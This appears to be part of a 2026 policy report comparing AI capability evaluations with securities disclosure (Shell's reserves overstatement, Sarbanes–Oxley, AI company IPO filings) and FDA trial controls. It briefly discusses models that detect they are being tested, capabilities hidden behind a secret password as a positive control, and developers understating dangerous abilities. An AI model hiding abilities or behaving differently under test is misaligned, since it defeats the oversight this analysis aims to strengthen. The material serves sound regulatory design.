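The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" in response to the announcement. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that advanced AI already brings tangible benefits, that many of the worst risks are speculative, and that safety research should proceed alongside development. The lost benefits would be considerable, particularly if the department took years to hire its staff and the pause lasted until then. The point about speculation is weaker, because proof that a superintelligence can disempower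 humanity might come too late to be useful.

Castro also warned that China would carry on and gain a decisive lead. Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt, largely agree that one country can't achieve it alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would start without one. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

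Tom's Guide reports that the Sanders–Casar bill remains in committee, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill since its referral to a Senate committee in September 2025. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Sanders and Casar wanted their ban to be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers in November, and Democrats did win both. But Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", so a new version would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

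## Securities disclosure and the companies that measure their own reserves

American securities law has depended since the 1930s on figures that companies calculate themselves. A company that sells shares to the public reports its own profits, debts and assets, and investors use those numbers to decide what to pay. Companies must follow common accounting rules. An outside auditor checks the accounts, and a separate board inspects the auditors' work. Senior officers sign statements that the reports are accurate, and investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue over false reports.

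A capability score is more like an oil company's estimate of its underground reserves than like revenue. In both cases, the company holds the data, its engineers have to interpret them, and the result depends on the method. In 2004, Shell announced that almost a quarter of the reserves it had reported didn't qualify.

### What Shell counted as proved

Oil companies could normally report only "proved" reserves to American investors. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004) quotes the definition, which covered oil and gas that technical data showed "with reasonable certainty" a company could extract from known reservoirs in later years, at the prices and costs on the date of the estimate. SEC staff explained in guidance in 2000 and 2001 that if a company is reasonably certain of its estimate, new data should lead it to raise the estimate much more often than lower it.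 For a remote new field, the staff wanted evidence such as signed sales contracts and firm development plans.

The staff's explanation lets regulators check years later whether a company was reasonably certain about its proved reserves. If the company keeps lowering them, it probably wasn't. A capability law could likewise let a developer report a model as "below the threshold" only if better testing would be much more likely to confirm that finding than to overturn it. One reversal might be bad luck, but reversals for three models out of five would suggest that the developer's tests were too weak.

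Between January and May 2004, Shell removed 4.47 billion barrels from its proved reserves for the end of 2002, counting gas as the equivalent amount of oil. The change cut its published estimate of future cash flows by about $6.6 billion. Its figures for earlier years were also wrong.

| Year | Barrels wrongly counted as proved | Share of reported reserves | Replacement ratio, as reported | Replacement ratio, corrected |
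|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3.78 billion | 18% | 182% | 134% |
| 1999 | 4.58 billion | 23% | 56% | −5% |
| 2000 | 4.84 billion | 25% | 69% | 50% |
| 2001 | 4.53 billion | 24% | 74% | 97% |
| 2002 | 4.47 billion | 23% | 117% | 121% |

The replacement ratio is the reserves a company adds in a year divided by the amount it produces. If the ratio is below 100%, the company's reserves are shrinking, and investors treat the ratio as an important sign of an oil company's health. The SEC found that Shell overstated its reserves partly because it wanted to show a strong ratio. In 2001 and 2002 the corrected ratio was higher than the reported one, because the overstatement had begun to shrink.

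In 1997, after its ratio had been behind its competitors' for several years, Shell asked a team to examine whether it was counting reserves too cautiously. The team considered American companies' method, which would have made Shell's figures directly comparable with theirs, but warned that the published total "may not benefit significantly". Shell kept its existing method for young fields but told local units to raise proved reserves in mature fields to the most likely volume. A most likely estimate has a substantial chance of being too high, which is hard to reconcile with "reasonable certainty", although the range of plausible volumes may be narrow in a field that has produced for years.

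The new method accounted for nearly 40% of the proved reserves Shell added in 1998. Shell's only public explanation was one sentence in its annual report, which said that estimation methods "have been refined during 1998". An AI developer could describe a change in its elicitation just as briefly in a system card. Shell's experience suggests that a company needs to specify its method in advance and also publish how much of any improvement came from a change of method.

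Shell counted in its reserves more than 550 million barrels from Gorgon, an undeveloped Australian gas field, without a sales contract, a firm development plan or a final decision to invest. None of its partners in the field had counted any. By December 2002, Shell staff considered the entry "dodgy" even under the company's own lenient guidelines, but Shell kept it in the total until 2004. According to an internal presentation, production forecasts in Nigeria seemed to have been "reverse engineered" to support the reserve figures.

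### The auditor who answered to the people he audited

To check these estimates internally, Shell employed one retired Shell petroleum engineer, who audited reserves around the world part-time and without staff. He visited a handful of operating units a year, so each unit was audited about once every four years or less often. He couldn't order a unit to follow the rules, and he reported to the managers of the exploration business, whose figures he was auditing. From January 1999 until September 2003, he rated no unit "unsatisfactory". At times he was more optimistic about a project than the local managers.

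But in February 2000 he did report that the Nigerian figures depended on large future increases in production, and he repeated the warning in his next two annual reports. In January 2002 he warned that some of Shell's practices were too lenient under the SEC's recent guidance. Executives received several similar warnings but left the reserves on the books. The head of exploration wrote to his colleagues in September 2002 that the market could "only be 'fooled'" under certain conditions, including high credibility.

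When Shell's exploration staff briefed the board's audit committee in October 2003, they left out an "unsatisfactory" audit of Nigeria from the previous month. The OpenAI board committee that oversees the company's capability findings could be just as poorly informed if staff filter the results. After the scandal, Shell gave its reserves auditor more resources, outside experts and direct access to the audit committee. An AI developer could give its evaluation team the same access to the board without waiting for a scandal.

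Shell settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings, paying a $120 million penalty and a symbolic $1 for its gains. The UK's Financial Services Authority fined it another £17 million, according to the announcement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Fines Shell £17,000,000 For Market Abuse* (2004). Investors' reaction cost much more than these penalties, as shares in one of Shell's two parent companies fell 7.5% on the day of its first announcement, a loss of about £2.9 billion.

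The boards asked the group's chairman and head of exploration to resign, and the chief financial officer stepped aside. Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Closes Enquiries Into Shell Individuals* (2005) records that the British regulator later investigated individuals but took no action against them. NYU Law's database of enforcement cases shows that the SEC began distributing about $113.5 million in compensation to more than 84,000 investors only in 2010.

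The SEC also used a form of liability that would be valuable in AI law. To prove fraud, it had to show that Shell acted intentionally or with severe recklessness, but it didn't need to show either to establish that Shell had kept inaccurate records and had poor internal controls. In the hypothetical California case, a developer reported a biology score of 41% when another of its teams had obtained 58%. An attorney general might never learn why the developer left out the higher score, but under a similar rule, failing to keep a proper record of that test would itself be a violation.

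### Attaching an expert's name to an estimate

In 2018 the SEC adopted stricter rules for mining companies. A company that reports mineral reserves must now base its estimates on the work of a "qualified person". This is a mining professional with at least five years of relevant experience and good standing in a recognised professional body that can discipline its members. For each important mine, the qualified person signs a technical report on the data and assumptions. When a company uses that report to sell shares, investors can sue the qualified person over errors in it.

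An AI law could require a qualified evaluator to sign each finding that a model is below a threshold, and to state the harness, the number of attempts and the main reasons the finding might be wrong. Requiring five years of experience would rule out most people who test frontier models, and there is no established professional body to discipline them, so legislators would have to start with a looser requirement.

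Expertise wouldn't be enough either. Shell's reserves auditor was an experienced reservoir engineer, but he lacked independence and authority. The mining rules only partly address independence, because they let a company use its own employee as the qualified person if it discloses the relationship. The signature requirement gives that person authority, because the company can't report reserves without their support. Similarly, an evaluator who could block a developer's statement by refusing to sign it would have more influence than one who could only warn the release team.

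### Enron and the chief executive's signature

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts in partnerships and reported profits it hadn't earned. It went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen employees shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had already lost its clients.

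Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify, for each annual and quarterly report, that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. Section 906 makes it a crime for them to certify a report they know doesn't comply, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison, or 20 if they do it wilfully.

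In October 2002, Shell's head of exploration wrote that "we would have a real problem" if he interpreted the disclosure requirements literally, and he mentioned Sarbanes–Oxley by name. The new law evidently worried him, but Shell didn't correct its reported reserves for another 15 months. Certification makes it harder for an executive to claim ignorance, and it works better when someone is likely to check.

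Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting each year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must give its own opinion on them. For AI evaluations, good controls would automatically log every test, send the highest score to the person who makes the release decision, and stop the sales team from changing the marking guide. An auditor could check these controls without knowing much biology. They wouldn't make a badly chosen test valid, but they would make it much harder to lose the 58% result.

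### Inspecting the inspectors

Sarbanes–Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller firms every three years. Part I.A of an inspection report lists audits in which the firm didn't gather enough evidence to support its opinion. A listing doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong, because an auditor can skip an important check and still approve accurate figures.

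Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 8% of the audits they reviewed at the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Deloitte and EY had rates of 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. PwC's rate represents six audits out of 64, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The rates at two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were about a third. Inspectors choose audits largely because they look risky, so these percentages don't estimate how many audits are deficient overall.

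The improvement may not be entirely real. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that the Big Four's rate would have been 17% if they had kept improving at their earlier pace. It also notes that the PCAOB published no staff study explaining the sudden gain, although it had published such a study the year before.

The board also changed over the same period. Its chair was forced out in July 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions that year, down from 51 the year before, and that its penalties fell by half. Canadian Accountant reports that the board survived an attempt to abolish it but lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff. The deficiency rate would fall if audits improved or if inspections became more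 lenient, so the rate alone can't show which happened.

Even before these changes, inspectors often found serious problems. The deficiency rate across all inspected firms was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Auditors had professional standards and decades of practice, so new AI verifiers will probably make at least as many mistakes. An inspector could sample their reports each year and check whether the evidence supported the conclusions. Publishing the results would help developers and governments choose a verifier, as long as the inspector kept its standards steady.

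### When a company prefers its own number

Companies often publish a measure of profit that leaves out costs they consider unusual or unhelpful. The SEC's Regulation G (2003) allows this but requires the company to also give the closest standard measure and reconcile the two.

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows why it is useful to reconcile adjusted figures with standard accounting. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a Bloomberg report that the company had an "adjusted" operating margin of 11%. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million under standard accounting, on revenue of $16.96 billion. An 11% margin on that revenue would be a profit of about $1.87 billion, so the reconciliation would have to account for a difference of roughly $2.4 billion. Investors can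 then judge whether the adjustments are reasonable.

A similar rule for benchmark scores would have improved OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could still have led with 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but it would also have had to show the 62.7% from the Standard harness and explain the difference. The two results used different harnesses and different reasoning efforts, and they can be reconciled in two ways using ARC Prize's published scores.

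| | Changing the harness first | Changing the effort first |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, maximum effort | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| Effect of the harness | +35.9 points | +45.1 points |
| Effect of reducing effort from maximum to high | +1.3 points | −7.9 points |
| Provider Adapter harness, high effort | 99.9% | 99.9% |

An accountant can add back excluded costs in any order without changing their size, but test settings interact, so the apparent effect of each one depends on the order in which they are changed. A benchmark rule would need to specify that order or require scores for every combination of settings, which would be expensive if a developer changed five. ARC Prize scored each combination only once, so chance might also explain a difference as small as 1.3 points.

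SEC staff also warn that a company may mislead investors if it calculates its preferred measure differently from one period to the next without explaining the change. The same principle, applied to benchmarks, would have required OpenAI to compare Astra with Sol using the same harness or state the difference in methods beside their scores.

For a dangerous ability, the standard figure should come from the strongest reasonable elicitation. The California developer could still publish its 41%, but it would have to publish the 58% just as prominently and explain that the difference came from removing refusals and turning on search. Someone would have to choose the standard set-up and keep it up to date.

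### What accounting has that AI testing lacks

Regulation G works because the standard number exists before the company publishes its own. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board sets the standard accounting measures. Its rules leave plenty of room for judgement, but two competent accountants will usually agree on a company's revenue. AI evaluators have no comparable body, and they still disagree about whether a model that cheats on a test has passed it.

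Accounting errors also tend to come out eventually, because a company can't pay its bills with profits it never made. Shell's estimate of its share of Oman's oil depended on forecasts that lost credibility when production there fell steeply in 2001. But the correction can be slow, as when Shell counted Gorgon's gas as reserves for seven years without selling any of it.

Customers provide a similar check on exaggerated claims about AI. If a developer claims that its model can do a week of programming and the model can't, customers will notice. They are less likely to notice when a developer understates a dangerous ability, because most of them never try to make a weapon. Outside researchers may discover the ability by finding a better way to elicit it. Otherwise, the first good evidence might be an attack, and the developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

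The incentives also differ, since Shell wanted to report high reserves and a developer trying to stay below a capability threshold wants to report a low number. Investors who relied on Shell's figure lost money when the truth came out, but the people put at risk by a developer's understatement may never have dealt with the company. Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares, so it would help the public only indirectly.

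### What AI developers have told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must give the SEC before selling shares to the public. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Anthropic told investors in the filing that Opus 5.5 had reduced customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. The result presumably depends on which tasks and customers Anthropic counted.

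Liability for such a claim can be strict. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material falsehood in the final registration statement without proving that the company intended to deceive them. If the 40% figure stayed in the final version and was materially wrong, an honest mistake in the measurement would be no defence for Anthropic. By contrast, the false-statement rule in California's SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

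Damages under section 11 could reach billions of dollars, but the section generally compensates investors only for losses below the offer price. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50. If a false claim pushed the price 7.5% below $83, the same percentage fall as Shell's, buyers in the offering would have lost about $6.1 billion. If the price fell but stayed above $83, investors would be left with an ordinary fraud claim, for which they would have to prove intent or severe recklessness.

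Vague predictions are legally safer for a company than specific ones. SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, told investors that its next AI model was expected to bring a "step change" in reasoning, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). The article places the prediction in the SEC's "audited annals", but a financial auditor's opinion doesn't cover a future model's abilities. SpaceX couldn't rely on the legal protection for forward-looking statements, which excludes initial public offerings, but it could argue that "step change" is too imprecise to be false. Courts often dismiss claims over vague praise, which gives companies the same reason to avoid numbers as SB 53 does.

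Anthropic's best-known statements about dangerous abilities are warnings. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company's draft prospectus said models' awareness of being tested places a "significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and that some abilities might come to light only after release. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that the public filing added that AI progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Such warnings are useful to the public, and they also give Anthropic some protection if its evaluations turn out to be wrong. The protection is incomplete because American courts have found that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened.

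Securities law is likely to be much better at punishing companies for exaggerating a model's abilities than for hiding them. Suppose Anthropic told investors that a model couldn't find serious software flaws, and the model turned out to be excellent at finding them. The share price might rise, and investors who had made money would have nothing to sue over. Investors would lose money only if the discovery led to a ban, an expensive delay or an accident.

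A regulator could use investor documents to check what a company tells safety officials. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models help build their successors, and the company claims it would lose to rivals if the plan failed. Anthropic therefore has a reason to tell investors that this work is going quickly. It has also told the public that its models haven't crossed its threshold for doubling the speed of that work. Those positions are compatible for now. If Anthropic later told investors that Claude had doubled its research output while telling regulators that the threshold was still far away, it would need to explain the discrepancy.

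OpenAI may soon face the same comparison. It filed confidentially in June and is expected to list by early 2027, according to Saini and Wang in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. Finding that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity limited what OpenAI could sell to ordinary customers, so investors will want to know how close its next model is to a threshold. OpenAI's lawyers would then have to check the answer under both securities law and the company's own safety framework.

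## Drug approval and the trials that sponsors run themselves

Drug regulators, like securities regulators, depend on companies' own measurements. But securities regulators mostly act after a company has published a false figure, while drug regulators examine the measurements before a new drug can be sold. The manufacturer, or *sponsor*, designs the trials, pays for them and recruits the doctors who run them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rarely runs a trial itself. It can rely on sponsors' trials because it sees the plan beforehand and the raw data afterwards, and can keep the drug off the US market until it is satisfied.

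### From the protocol to the decision

Before a sponsor gives an experimental drug to people in the United States, it files a protocol with the FDA that describes who will take part, what they will receive and what the doctors will measure. The FDA has 30 days to object before the first trial can start. If the sponsor hopes a large trial will support approval, it can also ask the agency to agree to the design in writing.

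When a sponsor files, the FDA also learns that the trial exists. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) explain in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* that sponsors must register every trial they intend to use in an application, and that the agency keeps a table of all these trials, where a trial stays even if it goes badly.

The protocol must name the primary outcome, the result that decides whether the trial succeeded, and the method of analysis. Suppose a drug does nothing and the sponsor measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is:

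1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

A sponsor that could choose its outcome after seeing the results would have a favorable one to report 40% of the time, compared with 5% if it chose beforehand. Pre-specification is useful even when the method is mediocre, because the sponsor can't replace the method once the results are in. Turner and colleagues don't claim that the methods sponsors and the FDA agree on are always the best.

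A random draw decides which patients get the drug and which get a placebo or an existing treatment. Many depressed people improve over several weeks whatever they take, and without a placebo group researchers would credit the drug for that improvement. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who rate their symptoms are told who received the drug, so their hopes are less likely to affect the ratings, although side effects sometimes reveal who received it.

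After the trial, the sponsor sends the FDA the data for each patient. The agency's statisticians repeat the planned analysis and try others, which matters most when patients drop out. If 100 patients start a drug, 60 finish and 45 of those improve, the success rate is 75% among those who finished and 45% among those who started. A sponsor that submitted only the 75% figure would hide the effect of the dropouts, but a statistician with all 100 records can calculate both rates.

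Reanalyzing a sponsor's data can't detect invented patients, so FDA inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trial and compare the data with the original medical records. They can't visit every site, but the sponsor doesn't know in advance which ones they will choose.

The FDA can refuse approval. Since 1962, federal law has required "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled trials that a drug works. If the evidence falls short, the agency sends a "complete response letter" that lists the problems, and the sponsor can try again. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* mentions such letters for several drugs that later reached the market, including Eli Lilly's Alzheimer's treatment Kisunla. The FDA began publishing these letters in bulk in 2025 but seems to have stopped, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause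 controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the FDA has also lowered its default requirement from two trials to one. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of beating the placebo by luck in one trial, its chance of doing so in both of two trials is about 0.06%, or one in 1,600. The agency can ask for other supporting evidence to make up some of the difference.

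The FDA has less leverage once a drug is on sale. It lets companies finish some safety and effectiveness studies after approval, and Hilzenrath found that many of these were behind schedule or overdue. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* describes more encouraging research, in which sponsors had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them. Both findings can be true, since a study can finish years late. A regulator that allows sales before testing is complete should expect to wait for the remaining results.

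### What happened to 74 antidepressant trials

Turner and colleagues compared what the FDA knew about antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals. They obtained the agency's reviews of 12 drugs it had approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. They recorded whether the FDA judged each trial positive on its pre-specified primary outcome. Then they searched for a journal article on each trial, writing to the manufacturer if they couldn't find one, and noted the result each article presented most prominently.

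| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA's files classed 51% of the trials as positive, but 94% of those published in journals (48 of 51) were presented as positive. Eleven of those 48 had missed their primary outcome. Nine of the 11 articles omitted that outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result.

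The published record also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the difference between the drug and placebo groups, divided by how much patients' scores varied. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. If patients' scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of people on the drug do better than the average person on placebo when the effect is 0.31, and about 66% do when it is 0.41.

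The comparison is persuasive because both sets of results came from the same sponsors and patients. Bad trial design can't explain the gap, which must have arisen when people decided what to write up and publish. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how much of it was due to sponsors and how much to journal editors. They also excluded articles that combined several trials, so they probably counted some published trials as unpublished. Every drug still beat placebo when they combined its trials in the FDA's results.

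*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* later found the same pattern in 105 trials, after adding 31 trials of newer drugs to the earlier sample. All but one of the positive trials were published, compared with 48% of the others, and ten negative trials were reported as positive when published. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, found that the bias was smaller for newer antidepressants but still present.

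A regulator may have the full record while the public does not. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* used FDA files on six antidepressants, but the copies released on request left out the average improvement in nine trials where the drug had not significantly outperformed placebo. Confidential reports to an AI regulator could leave outside researchers with similar gaps in the evidence.

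### The laboratory that invented results

The FDA's controls were weaker before the 1970s, particularly for animal safety studies. Manufacturers sent many of these studies to Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), an Illinois contractor and one of the largest toxicology laboratories in the country. In 1976 an FDA scientist, Adrian Gross, became suspicious of IBT's long-term rat study of the painkiller naproxen. Investigators discovered that large numbers of IBT's animals had died without proper examination. Some of its records marked animals "TBD", meaning "too badly decomposed" to examine. Investigators also found that IBT's staff had reported results for tests they never did.

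IBT had tested pesticides and industrial chemicals as well as drugs. American and Canadian regulators re-examined its pesticide studies and found most of them invalid, and manufacturers had to repeat much of the work on products already in use. In 1983 a jury convicted three former IBT executives of fraud.

The FDA had found serious problems at other laboratories too, including the drug company G.D. Searle's. In 1978 it issued rules for "good laboratory practice". Each study needs a director who is responsible for it and a written protocol. The laboratory must keep its raw data and specimens, and a quality assurance unit that doesn't work on the study must check it while it is under way. The FDA can inspect a laboratory and refuse to accept its studies.

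A statistician who reanalysed IBT's tables would have reproduced its false conclusions, because IBT had invented the numbers. A regulator that sees only an AI developer's spreadsheet of scores would have the same problem, so it needs the original records and some way to confirm that the tests took place.

### A public registry without fines

In 2007, Congress tried to close the gap between the FDA's files and the public record. The law it passed and a later regulation require sponsors to register many trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and post a summary of the results there, normally within a year of completion. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the site's more than 500,000 studies are exempt from these requirements, including the earliest-stage drug trials.

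*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 63.8% of the trials, including 40.9% on time. Companies did better than universities and other non-government sponsors, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few.

In 2026, results were still missing for 29.6% of the trials that were highly likely to fall under the law, according to an internal FDA analysis. On 30 March the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*, by the campaign group TranspariMED, cites an independent tracker that puts the missing share at 21.5%. TranspariMED blames the discrepancy on a badly written law,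 which forces the FDA to search each trial's files to work out whether its results must be reported. An AI capability law with complicated coverage rules could use up a small agency's time in the same way.

The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for reporting trial results late, or $3.65 million for a year's delay, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. But the agency starts with a private warning, and it sent only 232 of these between 2013 and April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. It issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021, to Acceleron Pharma. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight notices and no fines. The latest letters went to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, in October, according to Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance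 letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, expects the March reminders to bring in hundreds of missing results, because similar messages have worked in Europe. Christopher Morten of New York University worries that they are "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wants fines. Reminders probably work on researchers who forgot or never knew about the duty to report results, but they give a company little reason to reveal a result it wants to hide.

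The FDA gets much better compliance when it is deciding on an application, because a sponsor that withholds the data can't sell the drug. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* describes a form that tries to use that leverage for the registry by requiring sponsors of certain applications to certify that they have followed the reporting rules. The form can't do much about universities that run trials without ever applying to sell anything. AI developers want to sell their models, so a law could make release conditional on complete test reports, which would probably work better than fining developers for late reports.

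### Running an AI evaluation like a drug trial

Each of the FDA's controls has a fairly direct equivalent in AI.

| Drug trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Protocol filed before the trial | Test plan filed before the first scored run |
| Pre-specified outcome and analysis | Elicitation effort, number of attempts, scoring and decision rule fixed in advance |
| Control group and blinding | Comparison with people or models of known ability, and graders who don't know which answers came from which |
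| Data on every patient | Complete transcripts of every attempt |
| Reanalysis by FDA statisticians | Rescoring and reruns by the regulator |
| Site inspections | Checks of the logs, the equipment and the model version |
| No sale without approval | No release until the evidence suffices |

A developer would file its test plan with a regulator and receive an identification number for it. Every later run on those tasks, including runs by other teams, would have to carry that number. In the hypothetical California case, where one team got 41% after another had got 58%, the regulator would know that both results existed. The plan would also set choices such as the harness and the treatment of cheating, which produced such different scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

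Pre-specification works against the opposite temptation here, because a developer may want the lowest score instead of the highest. Suppose a duty begins at 50% and a model would solve 55% of all tasks of the relevant kind. On a random set of 100 tasks, it has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50%. If the developer can run five separate sets and report the lowest score, the chance that at least one falls below 50% is:

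1 − (1 − 0.13)^5 ≈ 0.50

The plan has to set a minimum for elicitation effort, rather than a fixed amount like the dose in a drug trial, because an attacker can keep trying new prompts and tools. The minimum should cover hours, amount of computing and range of methods, and evaluators should be able to go further as long as they report those results separately. If the plan set a maximum, the developer could stop before finding the model's full capability.

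Blinding the graders is easy if software removes the labels from the answers. Blinding the model is harder because, unlike a drug, it may detect that it is being tested, so evaluators would need tasks that look like ordinary use.

Complete transcripts would include the prompts, the model's answers, its use of tools and its refusals. A regulator wouldn't have to read them all. If a developer had scored 20 of 200 successful and failed attempts wrongly, a regulator that rescored 20 transcripts at random would find at least one error about 89% of the time. Some transcripts would contain dangerous biology or unpatched software flaws, so the regulator would need secure storage and staff with clearance to read them.

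Developers can also fabricate transcripts, as IBT fabricated data, but an AI regulator can repeat tests more easily than the FDA can. Repeating a drug trial requires new patients and often takes several years and tens of millions of dollars. A regulator with access to the same model can repeat part of an evaluation in days, and the European Commission already has the legal power to run its own evaluations. Results will vary from run to run, so one mismatch proves little, but if a model failed 59% of the developer's tasks and only 40% of the regulator's, the difference would need an explanation.

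### When the sponsor hopes to find nothing

A drug sponsor has to prove that its product works, so a bad trial usually hurts the sponsor. The published trials that Turner and colleagues found had a median of 153 patients. A trial of that size, with half the patients taking the drug and a true effect size of 0.31, would reach statistical significance only about 48% of the time. Doubling the number of patients would raise that to about 77%. A sponsor that believes in its drug therefore has a good reason to pay for a larger trial and run it carefully.

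An AI developer that wants to stay below a threshold has the opposite incentive. Suppose it recruits 153 novices, gives half of them the model, and tests how well they plan a laboratory procedure. If the model improves their performance by the same 0.31 standard deviations, the trial will fail to detect the effect about 52% of the time, and each failure lets the developer release the model with fewer safeguards. An AI law that copied the FDA's paperwork but not its burden of proof would therefore reward small and careless studies.

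The FDA has some experience with sponsors that hope their trials will find no difference between two drugs. When a company wants to show that a new antibiotic is about as good as an old one, missed doses and poor measurement can help it by making the two drugs look alike. The agency expects the sponsor to set the largest acceptable difference in advance and to show that the whole confidence interval stays within that limit. The sponsor also needs evidence that the trial could have detected a real difference.

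Diabetes drugs are a closer match, because the sponsor had to rule out a danger. In 2008, after research linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks, the FDA asked sponsors of new drugs for the condition to show that theirs didn't raise heart risk too much. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% interval for the relative risk had to be below 1.8. If it wasn't also below 1.3, the sponsor generally had to run a further trial after approval. For a drug that adds no risk, the number of heart attacks, strokes and similar events a trial needs for a 90% chance of meeting a limit *m* is roughly:

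4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln *m*)²

A limit of 1.8 requires about 120 events, and a limit of 1.3 requires about 610. An inconclusive trial counted against the sponsor, so the sponsor had to pay for the extra certainty. The FDA moved away from these fixed limits in 2020, but the same burden of proof would suit tests for dangerous capabilities.

A test that can't detect an ability can still produce a narrow interval, so an AI law could require a positive control, meaning a model that evaluators know has the ability. A developer could train a copy of its model to show the ability only when given a secret password, then give the copy to evaluators who don't know the password. If they can't bring out the ability, their failure to find it in the real model is little evidence that it is absent. Success would reveal less about the test than failure would, because a deliberately hidden ability may be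 easier to recover than one nobody has noticed.

Drugs also change less than models do. A tablet contains the same molecule years after its trial, and the manufacturer needs the FDA's approval before selling a version with a major manufacturing change. A developer may retrain a model every few weeks, and customers can improve it with better tools. The FDA's rules for medical devices that contain AI offer a useful approach to this problem. A manufacturer can file a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A capability law could treat small model updates the same way and require a full new test for anything outside the plan.

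Even an unchanged drug can become more dangerous when people learn to use it differently. OxyContin tablets were designed to release the painkiller slowly, but users discovered that crushing them released the full dose at once. In 2010, about 15 years after the original approval, the manufacturer introduced a tablet that was harder to crush. An unchanged AI model can likewise become more dangerous when someone finds a way around its safeguards, and that person can share the method online the same day. Approval of a model would need to lapse or reopen when such a method appears, so someone would have to keep looking for new methods after approval.

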